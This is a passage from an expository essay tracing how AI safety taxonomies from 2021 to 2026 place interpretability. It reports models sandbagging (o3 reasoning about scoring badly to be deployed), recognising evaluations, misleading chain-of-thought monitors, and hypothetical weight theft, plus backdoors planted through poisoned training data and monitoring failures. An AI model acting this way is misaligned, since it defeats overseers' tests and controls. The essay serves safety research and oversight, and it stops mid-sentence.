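Olah also had a theory about how interpretability changes as models grow. He thought very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to form clean concepts and form confused ones instead. As models grow further, their concepts become clearer. He had found InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet from 2012. He expected the improvement to continue up to about human-level performance, after which models would develop concepts that were still clear but increasingly alien to people.

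In a review about a year after the post, Daniel Filan wrote that the strongest argument against this line of work was that it might not be tractable. He considered two image classifiers thin evidence for a trend. Activation maximisation still produced bizarre images when the search was loosely constrained, which suggested to Filan that researchers did not know what the neurons represented. Even if a network uses human concepts, people may not be able to find them in its weights, just as neuroscientists have great difficulty recovering human concepts from the wiring of a brain. Go offered a test of microscope AI, because programs had become stronger than any human player. People had learned a good deal from the programs' moves, but Filan knew of no new knowledge of Go that anyone had gained by looking inside the programs.

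By then Olah's team had published its work on the connections between neurons, which partly explained how a network computed its answers. The team had inspected neurons and weights by hand, and Filan did not expect this to scale. Filan thought some directions in the research were promising, but that readers of Hubinger's post would have to defer to already optimistic researchers to be convinced of this.

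## 2021 to 2022: transparency under monitoring

Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the 2021 scheme, had doubts similar to Filan's about whether interpretability research would pay off. These doubts help to explain why the scheme's list of twelve problems has no entry for interpretability. In 2022 Hendrycks published a second list of twelve, which includes interpretability under the name "transparency" and gives it the top mark for importance and the bottom mark for tractability.

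### Four areas and twelve problems

Hendrycks wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. They present their list as a revised and expanded version of the 2016 list, which Schulman and Steinhardt had also helped to write. They define the four areas by what each does about hazards, meaning sources of possible harm. Robustness research helps systems withstand hazards, and monitoring identifies them. Alignment gives systems the right goals, and systemic safety reduces hazards in the setting where people use the systems.

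Tables in the appendix divide these areas into twelve problems. The two under robustness are rare, extreme events, such as a self-driving car meeting a stop sign printed on a shirt, and attackers who craft inputs to fool a system. Monitoring has three: detecting anomalies, making a model's outputs represent what it knows, and finding hidden functions. Alignment has five: getting systems to learn human values that are hard to measure, turn that knowledge into action, resist gaming the stand-ins for those values, help people clarify what they value, and avoid unintended consequences. The two under systemic safety are using machine learning to defend computers against attack and using it to help leaders make better-informed decisions.

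Some of these are problems from 2016 under new names. Reward hacking became proxy gaming, and negative side effects became unintended consequences. But the 2016 list covered only accidents, while the new one also covers hackers, malicious users and political leaders who make rash decisions in a crisis.

The biggest change since 2016 was that models' abilities had become harder to predict. A network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, can do little more than classify digits. But larger versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do arithmetic that nobody had explicitly taught them. In one experiment, a model's performance on new examples suddenly rose from chance to perfect while its performance on its training examples stayed level. Users of a model that relates images to text discovered after its release that adding "generated by Unreal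 Engine" (a video-game engine) to their requests greatly improved the pictures they made with it.

These surprises gave inspection a new purpose, which was to find out what a model can do. In 2016 the worry was that a cleaning robot would clean badly or break things, so an engineer knew roughly which behaviour to look for. The developers of a large model may not know which abilities to worry about, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it is hard to release a model safely without knowing its abilities.

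### The nearest entries in 2021

None of the twelve problems has transparency or interpretability in its name, and neither word occurs in the body of the paper or in its tables. "Interpretability" appears in the reference list, in the title of a survey that Hendrycks and colleagues cite when they ask for outputs that "faithfully" represent a model's understanding. In their introduction, however, they give "inscrutable weights" as one reason why the safety methods of ordinary software engineering will not be enough.

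Hendrycks explained the omission in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter's *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk*. The four researchers had picked specific problems related to transparency, such as making models honest and detecting emergent functions, instead of making a broad call for interpretability. They thought these problems were more tractable and more neglected. The choice also suited the audience, because Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety and hoped to win them over with interesting problems on which they could make steady progress.

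The first of the related problems, representative outputs, includes calibration. Hendrycks and colleagues think the harder part is keeping a model calibrated on data unlike its training data, and they would like models to express uncertainty in more informative ways. A model might say that event A has a 60% chance if event B occurs and a 25% chance if it doesn't. If B has a 40% chance, the overall chance of A is

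$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.39.$$

If B happens, an operator who has heard only "39%" needs a new estimate, but one who has heard both conditional figures already knows to expect 60%.

Honest outputs, which are a form of transparency, come under the same heading. The language models of 2021 produced fluent explanations that were entirely fabricated, and gave different ones when asked again. They also sometimes gave worse answers than they were capable of. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted methods that would give people who monitor a model an accurate impression of what it believes.

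A second problem is the backdoor, or trojan, which is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and triggers later. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that guards a building and works normally until somebody wears a particular piece of jewellery, when it lets that person in. An attacker can edit the model's weights directly, or upload a few doctored images, sentences or pieces of code to websites from which developers collect training data. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the fault. Suppose the trigger occurs in one input in a million. The chance that at least one of 10,000 randomly chosen test inputs contains it is

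$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01,$$

or about 1%.

To improve detectors, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a contest in which some researchers plant backdoors and others look for them. The contest resembles Olah's auditing game, but participants can use any method that finds the backdoor, even one that doesn't explain how the model works.

The third entry, emergent hazardous capabilities, comes closest to interpretability. Most of its suggestions are for better tests, such as a growing collection of tasks that screen models for the ability to run malicious code or write convincing falsehoods. One sentence proposes predicting a model's capabilities "given only its weights". Such a method might reveal abilities that standard requests do not bring out, which tests can miss because, as the Unreal Engine trick shows, a test reveals an ability only if somebody thinks of the right request.

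Hendrycks and colleagues also anticipated models that would behave differently under inspection. As a precedent, they cite simulated organisms that evolved to detect monitoring, "played dead" until it ended, and then behaved as before. Volkswagen's engineers did something similar on purpose when they built cars to cheat emissions tests. If a capable model did the same, more tests would not help much, and people would need evidence from another source, such as the model's internals. This is a strong argument for interpretability, though in 2021 it was not presented under that name.

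### The entry for transparency in 2022

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) kept the four areas but addressed readers interested in existential risk (x-risk), a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The 2021 paper had left this concern mostly implicit because Hendrycks feared that it would put off academic readers. Both papers list twelve problems, but several in the 2022 list are different.

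| Area | Problems in 2021 | Problems in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Black swans and tail risks; adversarial robustness | Adversarial robustness |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; representative outputs; hidden model functionality | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; trojans |
| Alignment | Value learning; translating values to action; proxy gaming; value clarification; unintended consequences | Honest AI; power aversion; moral decision-making; value clarification |
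| Systemic safety | ML for cybersecurity; informed decision making | ML for cyberdefence; ML for improving epistemics; cooperative AI |

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe transparency research as an effort to help people understand the inner workings of AI models. They hope transparency tools will expose deception, identify emergent capabilities and help people anticipate failures. Successful tools would let a person predict a model's behavior in various situations "without testing it".

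This is a useful goal because researchers could check whether they had reached it. They could give one group of people a tool and another group nothing, ask both to predict a model's behaviour on unusual inputs, and then run the model. The goal also differs from Goh's standard. A readable version of a network might replace it without loss of accuracy but be as long as an operating system, and a person might still be unable to predict anything from it. However, Hendrycks and Mazeika do not propose a benchmark for their goal or say how many situations a person would have to predict, or how accurately.

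Honesty moved out of monitoring, in the opposite direction from most of the changes. In 2021 honest outputs were included under monitoring to help the people who monitor a model. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika counted dishonesty, like the tendency to seek power, as a hazard in the model itself, so they put honest AI under alignment, where it is the first entry. Calibration stayed in monitoring as "interpretable uncertainty". The change fits a revised abstract of the 2021 paper, in which Hendrycks and colleagues describe alignment as "reducing inherent model hazards".

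Some interpretability research moved to alignment along with honesty. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that research on honest AI involves finding out what models hold to be true, "perhaps by analyzing their internal representations". A good technique would detect when a model's representations conflict with its outputs. Under this scheme, training a probe to read a model's beliefs from its activations counts as alignment research, while using the same probe to look for an unexpected capability counts as monitoring.

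### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Hendrycks and Mazeika rate each problem from one to three dots on three factors. Transparency gets three dots for importance, one for neglectedness and one for tractability. A single dot for neglectedness means that plenty of people already work on the problem.

The 2022 table doesn't explain what the number of dots means, but the similar 2021 table does. In the 2021 table, three dots for importance mean that progress on the problem would directly reduce the risk of the more plausible permanent catastrophes. One dot for neglectedness means that the problem is one of the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. One dot for tractability means that even a large research effort is unlikely to be very fruitful at present, perhaps because the field lacks the right concepts or the work needs much more advanced AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika call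 their ratings rough estimates.

In the post *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside rate transparency as important because models would be "far more controllable" if people could intuitively understand what the models were doing. They don't consider it neglected, because it has a large community and many funders. Businesses also want it, since customers such as hospitals hesitate to rely on a black box.

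The post is harsh about the tractability of transparency research, which it says had been "struggling to find a solid line of attack throughout its existence" and had missed its own goals. Its example of a missed goal is using transparency tools to find a function that another person has implanted in a network, which is the task in Olah's auditing game. The post dismisses nearly all work on saliency maps as bad, and repeats the criticism that tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US military's research agency, had produced nothing solid. It adds that insights from transparency research had not helped anyone improve a model, as Olah had hoped they would when he described deliberate design.

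Hendrycks saw a good side to transparency research having no effect on capabilities. He and Mazeika worry that some safety research mainly makes models more capable, and they ask researchers to improve safety without also improving capabilities. By that standard, transparency research was harmless. Its lack of effect also answers, for the time being, the worry that interpretability would speed up AI development, but that would change if the research started to work.

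Hendrycks and Mazeika advise a researcher who is choosing a problem to consider the product of the three factors. They do not treat the dots as numbers, but doing so shows how the ratings compare. Transparency scores

$$3 \times 1 \times 1 = 3,$$

the lowest of the twelve. Trojans score $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$, and honest AI scores $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$, joint highest with power aversion, moral decision-making and cyberdefence. These differences depend heavily on where one problem ends and the next begins. Reading beliefs from a model's activations counts as neglected and fairly tractable under honest AI, and as part of a crowded and struggling field under transparency.

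Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that the three factors help an individual judge where one more researcher would do the most good, but are a poor guide for a whole field. If everybody left the crowded problems, those would soon be neglected, so a low score doesn't mean that people should stop working on transparency. In a later conference talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks called transparency "a generally good tool" and mentioned "some questions of tractability", but thought it worth having lots of people try to make progress. One subject Hendrycks singled out was evidence that language models may contain something like their own learning algorithm, which runs while they read a prompt. Hendrycks later became more critical of mechanistic interpretability.

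In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues left out interpretability in favour of more tractable and neglected problems. In 2022 Hendrycks included it despite still rating it as crowded and intractable, most likely because the purpose of the list had changed. A list of what could reduce existential risk has more reason to include an important problem than a list meant to attract researchers, who would probably get stuck on it.

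### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain their four areas with an equation from risk analysis:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}.$$

Here "hazard" means how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. To reduce the risk from chemical leaks, a company can use less dangerous chemicals, build its plant far from towns, or give its workers protective clothing. According to Hendrycks and Mazeika, in AI, alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety can reduce all three.

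Monitoring counts as a reduction in exposure because people can stop a danger they notice before it reaches anyone. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to recommend drug doses, and each year the model recommends ten dangerous ones. Each could do 100 units of harm, so the hazard is $10 \times 100 = 1{,}000$. Nurses notice half of the dangerous recommendations, so the exposure of patients is 0.5. Infusion pumps with upper limits prevent most of the harm from the rest, which leaves a vulnerability of 0.2. The risk is $1{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 100$ units of harm a year.

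| Change (all figures invented) | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability | Risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 |
| A monitor catches 80% of dangerous doses, and staff withhold them | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Retraining removes 80% of dangerous recommendations | 200 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Better pumps prevent 80% of the remaining harm | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 20 |

With the monitor in place, the model still recommends ten dangerous doses a year, but fewer of them reach a patient. A footnote to the 2021 paper illustrates this with a wet floor. A fan reduces the hazard by drying the floor, while a warning sign, like the monitor, leaves the hazard in place but keeps people away from it.

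Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that the equation is "notional" and that the multiplication sign only indicates interaction. In the example, the factors are unlikely to stay independent. If the nurses come to rely on the monitor and stop checking doses themselves, the patients' exposure is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the risk is 40. False alarms could raise the risk further. If the model makes 10,000 recommendations a year and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the staff will get about 100 false alarms along with eight true ones, and they may start to ignore all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and ask for detectors that miss little and raise few false alarms.

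### Effects of transparency on the other terms

Placing transparency under monitoring suggests that it works by reducing exposure. It does so when an inspector finds a backdoor and the company decides not to release the model. But if the company removes the backdoor instead, the hazard itself is smaller.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper includes, as an example, a completed questionnaire about Neural Cleanse, a method that other researchers published in 2019 for finding trojans in neural networks. The method searches for input patterns that could serve as triggers. The patterns it recovers don't look like the original triggers, but researchers can use them to detect a trojan and to train the network out of the bad behaviour. The questionnaire lists transparency among the factors that such work improves. It also says that this line of research may lead to methods for "reducing exposure and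 eliminating the hazard" of a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until people can no longer correct it and then turns on them.

Developers could also use interpretability during training. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that techniques for reading an assistant's internal computation could allow developers to punish deception according to the mechanisms the assistant has learned. If this worked, it would reduce the hazard by making the assistant less deceptive. It could also fail in the way Olah and his co-authors had foreseen, by teaching the model to hide its deception from the tool. The hazard would then remain, and exposure would rise because the monitor would no longer catch the deception.

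Transparency can also reduce vulnerability. If the hospital learned from the model's internals that the model confuses two drugs with similar names, it could set stricter pump limits for those drugs while still using the faulty model. Hendrycks and Mazeika also extend the equation by dividing the risk by people's ability to cope with an accident. An operator who understands why a system failed will usually recover sooner, but Hendrycks and Mazeika note that the ability to cope may be zero once people have lost control of a powerful AI system.

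These effects are indirect, which is the obvious defence of the original placement. Hendrycks and Woodside's post takes this view when it repeats the criticism that calibration research, "like work in transparency", helps operators and inspectors without directly reducing inherent hazards. But transparency's effect on exposure is also indirect. A tool that finds a dangerous dose protects nobody until a pharmacist withholds it, just as a tool that finds a backdoor leaves the model unchanged until an engineer retrains it. If transparency gets credit for the pharmacist's response, it should also get credit for the engineer's. Hendrycks and Mazeika give some support to this broader view elsewhere in their paper, where they include transparency, along with redundancy and fail-safes, among the general principles of safe design that can improve safety "in numerous respects".

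### Transparency as one of three areas

After matching the four areas to the equation, Hendrycks and Mazeika offer another way to divide the field. They write that much safety research could go under AI security, transparency or machine ethics. AI security aims to make models cope with adversaries, transparency aims to help people understand and reason about AI systems, and machine ethics aims to create artificial agents that behave ethically.

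Transparency is one of four topics within monitoring in the first division and one of three main areas in the second. The same two researchers proposed both divisions in one section of their paper, so the difference can't reflect a change in their opinion of transparency research. They also gave transparency research the lowest possible rating for tractability.

The second division also defines transparency slightly more broadly, because it no longer mentions a model's inner workings. Interpretable uncertainty would fit there, and Hendrycks and Woodside call it "an important part of interpretability" even though they list it separately. Other topics could go in two places. A trojan detector belongs to AI security if the concern is the attacker who planted the trojan, and to transparency if the aim is to learn what the model will do. Honest AI could be transparency or machine ethics, depending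 on whether researchers are trying to read a model's beliefs or to make it state them truthfully. Using machine learning to improve political leaders' forecasts does not clearly belong in any of the three, which may be why Hendrycks and Mazeika claim to cover only a large share of the field.

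## 2023 to 2026: interpretability in surveys and consensus reports

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after Hendrycks and Mazeika rated transparency research as important but barely tractable. Large language models soon dominated AI safety research, and the field became too large for short lists by a handful of researchers. Long surveys replaced them, followed by consensus reports with a hundred or more contributors. Many experts could accept the place such a report gives to interpretability, so it is better evidence of general opinion than one group's scheme, although some of the wording is bound to be a compromise.

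### Interpretability as an objective

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making AI systems do what people intend, begins with four properties that an aligned system should have: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). A controllable system stays subject to human oversight and intervention, and an ethical one follows human norms and values. Interpretability requires that people can understand the system's "inner reasoning", especially the inner workings of neural networks.

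The survey lists interpretability again among the methods of assurance, which developers use to check a system after training it. DeepMind's 2018 scheme also put interpretability under assurance, but it included the means of stopping a running system there too, which the survey places mainly under controllability.

So "interpretability" can name either a goal or a means, and the difference matters when a better means is available. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models that recommend drug doses. Both have the same safety record, but doctors can follow the reasoning of only one. If the hospital wants interpretability only to catch dangerous doses, and a cheaper test catches them just as well, it can choose either model. If interpretability is a goal, the opaque model is worse however well it does on the test. Developers who treat interpretability as a goal also have a reason to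 build a different kind of model, perhaps a less accurate one, whereas those who treat it as a method of checking only have a reason to build better tools.

The survey defends the goal of interpretability mostly by its uses. Interpretability makes safety assessments possible, and it lets users and other affected people understand decisions, which makes human supervision possible. It can be a design requirement even if few people value it for its own sake, but the argument would weaken if people found a way to assess and supervise systems without understanding them.

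### Interpretability among eighteen challenges

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) classifies obstacles rather than desirable properties. It identifies 18 challenges in three categories (scientific understanding, development and deployment methods, and sociotechnical challenges) and poses more than 200 research questions about them.

Interpretability comes under development and deployment methods rather than scientific understanding, because the complaint is that tools for interpreting or explaining a language model's behaviour either don't exist or aren't faithful to what the model does. One reason to doubt the tools is that they depend on questionable abstractions, such as the assumption that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Another is that a model may use concepts that people don't have, as Olah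 expected of very capable models. Researchers also lack reliable ways to test explanations, so they can mistake a plausible one for a correct one.

A list of challenges makes every topic on it look unsolved, so the entry is weak evidence that interpretability is less promising than other research. But the third doubt is more serious than the others, because a good test would let researchers find out which abstractions work, and without one they may not notice that a tool has failed.

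### Safety guarantees that do not depend on interpretability

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. It divides the work by the three components needed to produce that guarantee, none of which is an explanation of the system's internals. A world model describes how the system's environment behaves, and a safety specification states what must or must not happen in it. A verifier then shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or establishes an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

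A simplified version of the hospital example shows how this can work. Suppose a neural network recommends single doses of a drug. In the world model, a dose of $D$ milligrams spreads evenly through a volume of $V$ litres in the patient's body, and $V$ is never less than 30. The specification says that the concentration must not exceed 20 milligrams per litre. The verifier can then show that

$$\frac{D}{V} \le \frac{D}{30} \le 20 \quad \text{whenever } D \le 600.$$

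If the hospital uses a pump that blocks any dose above 600 milligrams, the specification holds regardless of what the network recommends, and nobody has to inspect the network's activations.

The weak point is the world model. It doesn't have to describe everything, but it should cover all the effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution, as the 30-litre minimum does. Suppose the verifier shows that the probability of a violation is at most $\varepsilon$ when the world model is adequate, and the probability that it is inadequate is $\delta$. Then

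$$P(\text{violation}) \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important, such as a second drug the patient is taking, the overall limit is still about 1%.

The example is also easy because safety depends on a single number. Nobody has a comparable world model for a general-purpose assistant that writes code, gives advice and uses the internet.

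This leaves interpretability with a supporting role. If engineers train a neural network to serve as the world model, people will need a way to find what it omits. Interpretability could also help turn parts of a network into a form that a verifier can handle. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes this as distilling learned algorithms into formally verified code, which resembles Olah's idea of running a compiler in reverse. Distillation would probably work for only some of what a network has learned. Similarly, a physicist can usually write a program for a rocket-steering method she has discovered, but not for how she recognises her mother's face.

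### The Singapore Consensus of 2025

The Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 meeting where more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed research priorities. It groups technical research by the stage at which it helps. Risk assessment estimates how likely and severe a harm is, development makes a system safer before release, and control involves monitoring the system after release and intervening when necessary. As in conventional engineering, development consists of specifying what the system should do, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification.

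"Interpretability" is a heading under verification, where its purpose is to provide evidence that a system is trustworthy, based on insight into why the system behaves as it does. It covers mechanistic interpretability, tracing outputs to features of the input, judging whether written reasoning is faithful, tracing behaviour to training examples, and studying a system's goals.

The contributors thought that mechanistic techniques "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition". If the techniques were thorough enough, developers could use them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Developers could also use the techniques to check other safety methods, for example by examining whether a model trained to forget how to make a biological weapon still contained the knowledge in suppressed form. The contributors wanted techniques that would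 work on large models and find flaws better than "black-box" methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

Interpretability has a different role in the discussion of honesty, where it helps make the specification meaningful as well as check whether a system meets it. As the 2025 Consensus uses the term, whether a false statement is dishonest depends on what the system "believes". The contributors wrote that mechanistic techniques could determine this in some cases, and that in others honesty had no working definition.

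As part of control, operators can also monitor the system's "internal cognition", so a probe for deception would be a verification tool before release and a control tool afterwards.

### The 2026 edition

The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, appeared in July 2026. It kept the three areas and added a fourth, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It dropped the heading "Interpretability" and moved the topics under it to different parts of the document.

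| Topic | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | Verification: "Interpretability" | Verification: "Understanding system behavior and cognition" |
| Faithfulness of written reasoning | Verification: "Interpretability" | Control |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | Verification: "Interpretability" | Building the system |
| Tracing outputs to input features | Verification: "Interpretability" | No entry |
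| Studying a system's goals | Verification: "Interpretability" | No entry |
| Cognitive science of AI models | No entry | Verification: "Understanding system behavior and cognition" |

Two of these moves put a topic at the stage where people would use it. Developers can use links between behaviour and training data to choose better data, and operators can read a model's reasoning while it works. The passage on written reasoning barely changed between editions. Both describe models that claimed to have reasoned their way to an answer logically when they had exploited a hint, such as the correct answer always being "B". The move to control therefore doesn't reflect a new view of whether the reasoning is faithful.

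The 2026 edition does take a more cautious view of mechanistic interpretability. It drops the claim that theField "uniquely" allows people to assess a model's cognition. It still describes the techniques as unique ways to identify deception and other harmful behaviour, but calls it unclear "if and how much unique, practical value" they offer. The main goal it sets for this research is now to find out whether new techniques have practical advantages over existing ones. The passage on honesty now says mechanistic techniques can "suggest" what a system takes to be true, where the 2025 edition said they could "determine" it.

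This is better evidence of a change of opinion than most comparisons between taxonomies, because mechanistic interpretability stayed under verification and the definition of verification stayed the same. Caution is still needed because some of the contributors were different, and the 2026 edition gives most topics a short list of challenges, so some criticism was inevitable. But the criticism of mechanistic interpretability is unusually basic, since it is about whether the method adds anything. By comparison, the 2026 edition criticises red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, for sometimes missing vulnerabilities, but still describes it as effective.

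The summary for policymakers supports the same conclusion. For each of seven areas, from cyberattacks to loss of control, it lists the research that experts consider most urgent and cites the relevant parts of the main report. It never cites the part on understanding system behaviour and cognition. The priorities for loss of control include keeping models' written reasoning honest and readable, but not studying their internals. Formal verification is also missing from all seven areas, so the omission of interpretability may reflect a preference for methods that can help soon.

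According to the 2026 edition, some developers had nevertheless started to use interpretability to supplement their alignment tests and to monitor models as they run. One reason to want such evidence is that behavioural tests have become harder to trust. When Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The suggested remedies don't include interpretability; they are to remove the clues that reveal a test, make tests harder to game, watch for suspicious behaviour and design controls that are harder to evade.

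In the other topic under the new heading, the cognitive science of AI models, researchers try to understand models through behavioural experiments like those in psychology. They try to predict what a model will do from the task it was trained on, or study whether it has a consistent character that carries over to new situations. This work could provide some understanding of a model without analysing its activations, so it both competes with and complements mechanistic interpretability. But the contributors doubt that it can provide very strong assurances.

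### The International AI Safety Report

Whereas the Singapore documents set research priorities, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives governments an assessment of the evidence without recommending policies. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. This second edition, published in February 2026, is organised around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how people can manage them.

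The risks fall into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Opacity is not one of them, nor was it one of the five problems of 2016. Interpretability appears in the chapter on managing risks, first as something scientists lack and later as something developers can use.

Interpretability first appears in a list of ten challenges for policymakers, where one heading under gaps in scientific understanding is "Model outputs cannot yet be reliably explained". Researchers often can't isolate the part of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. Interpretability techniques require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

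Without the numerical assurances of reliability that engineers give in mature safety-critical industries, it is harder to set standards for safety tests, design oversight, or decide who is liable when a system causes harm. Better interpretability is one way to provide this assurance, but better tests or mathematical proofs might also provide some of it.

Later in the chapter, Bengio and colleagues list 17 technical safeguards in three groups: methods for developing safer models, methods for monitoring and controlling them, and tools for tracking AI systems and their outputs in the wider world. "Interpretability and safety verification tools" are in the first group. The placement is slightly odd, since inspecting a model does not by itself make it safer. The entry also covers mathematical proofs of safety, and both are meant to give more rigorous assurance that a model has particular safety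 properties.

The second group lists monitors that read a model's internal computation separately from monitors that read its chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues consider internal monitors an efficient way to detect deception, but not yet robust or reliable. They call chain-of-thought monitoring effective for spotting flaws in a model's reasoning, but warn that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead.

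Some of their own evidence comes from reading chains of thought. In one evaluation, testers gave OpenAI's o3 model questions about dangerous capabilities and told it that it might lose some of its abilities if it scored high. The model's reasoning included questions about whether this was a test of alignment and whether it should deliberately do badly to be deployed, which a test score alone would not have revealed.

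Interpretability tools had a much weaker record. The report cites a proof of concept in which tools for analysing a language model's internals helped evaluators identify harmful behaviour, and notes that Anthropic began using such tools in 2025 to study its models' awareness of their situation. But Bengio and colleagues found that interpretability and formal verification had seen little use in production systems, whereas developers trained almost all leading models to resist attacks. They also found that interpretability tools rarely performed as well as the alternatives, and that experts disagreed considerably about how promising they were. The report's evidence ended in December 2025, so these findings do not contradict the wider use that the Singapore contributors described seven months later.

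The International AI Safety Report and the 2026 Singapore Consensus both express doubts about whether current interpretability tools can compete with simpler methods. These doubts are better treated as one influential assessment than as two independent ones, because the groups behind the documents overlapped. Yoshua Bengio chaired the Report and sat on the steering committee of the Consensus. Stephen Casper helped write both, and Sören Mindermann, a scientific adviser on the Report, was a lead writer of the Consensus.

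### Goal, gap or method of checking

The documents give interpretability three main roles, and some give it more than one.

| Document | What it sorts | Where interpretability appears | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Alignment* | Properties of an aligned system, and research that promotes them | One of four objectives; also under assurance | Goal and method of checking |
| *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* | Obstacles to assurance | Development and deployment methods | Gap in knowledge and tools |
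| *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | Components of a safety guarantee | Not one of the three components | Possible aid to building or checking them |
| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Research by stage of a system's life | Verification, under its own name | Method of checking |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Research by stage, plus societal resilience | Verification, under a broader heading | Method of checking, of uncertain value |
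| Bengio and colleagues | Capabilities, risks and ways to manage them | Gaps in scientific understanding; technical safeguards | Gap in knowledge and method of checking |

Only the 2023 survey makes interpretability a goal. In 2025, DeepMind's researchers gave it another role, calling it an enabler of other safety measures.

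## 2025: interpretability as an enabler in DeepMind's four risk areas

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AI. The approach is meant for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because they thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, they mostly chose measures that developers could quickly add to their existing training methods.

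### Four areas of risk

The four areas differ in who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, the user intentionally gets an AI system to cause harm that its developer did not want. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it. Structural risks come from the interactions of many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented the harm.

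Suppose a hospital's AI model recommends a fatal dose of a drug. This is misuse if a murderer tricked the model into helping, and misalignment if the model knew the dose was dangerous. It is a mistake if the patient's allergy was missing from the records the model reads because a nurse had mentioned it only in conversation. Structural risks arise on a larger scale. For example, people might hand over more and more political and economic decisions to AI systems until humanity has lost control, although nobody chose that result.

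"Knowingly" has a very broad meaning here. A system counts as knowing something if the information is anywhere in the system or its training process, even if the system can't put it into words. Shah and colleagues suggest several tests for this, including whether researchers could train a probe to read the information from the activations. A model that rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority is therefore misaligned, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. Although opacity is not a risk area, an interpretability tool helps to define the border between misalignment and mistakes. That border is hard to find in practice because a probe can miss information that is present.

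Shah and colleagues say that their scheme is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The definitions also leave out harm that the developer intends, such as when a developer deliberately builds a model to help itself seize power. This is not misuse or misalignment, since both require harm that the developer did not intend, and it is not a mistake or a structural risk, since those are harms that nobody intends.

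The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to prevent most severe harm from mistakes. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't create. The company's announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), calls the third area "accidents" instead of "mistakes". This could confuse readers of the 2016 list, where accidents included most of what the 2025 scheme calls misalignment.

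### Two lines of defence against misalignment

Developers defend against misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. They restrict access, watch for suspicious use, protect the weights from theft and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Defending against misalignment is more complicated, because developers can't keep the model away from its own capabilities.

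The plan starts from an ideal that Shah and colleagues call informed oversight. Overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the system knew when it produced an output and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output. The first condition is a demanding form of transparency, which the plan tries to approach mainly through amplified oversight rather than interpretability.

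Amplified oversight uses AI systems to help people judge work that they could not easily judge alone. Suppose a model drafts a contract of several thousand pages. A lawyer would need a very long time to check it, but a second model could search for flaws and show the lawyer a few suspicious lines. In debate, the version that DeepMind favours, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers and a human judge decides who is right. Each claim can rest on several smaller claims, which the debaters can dispute in turn. If every claim rests on 10 others and the debate goes five levels deep, there are

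$$10^5 = 100{,}000$$

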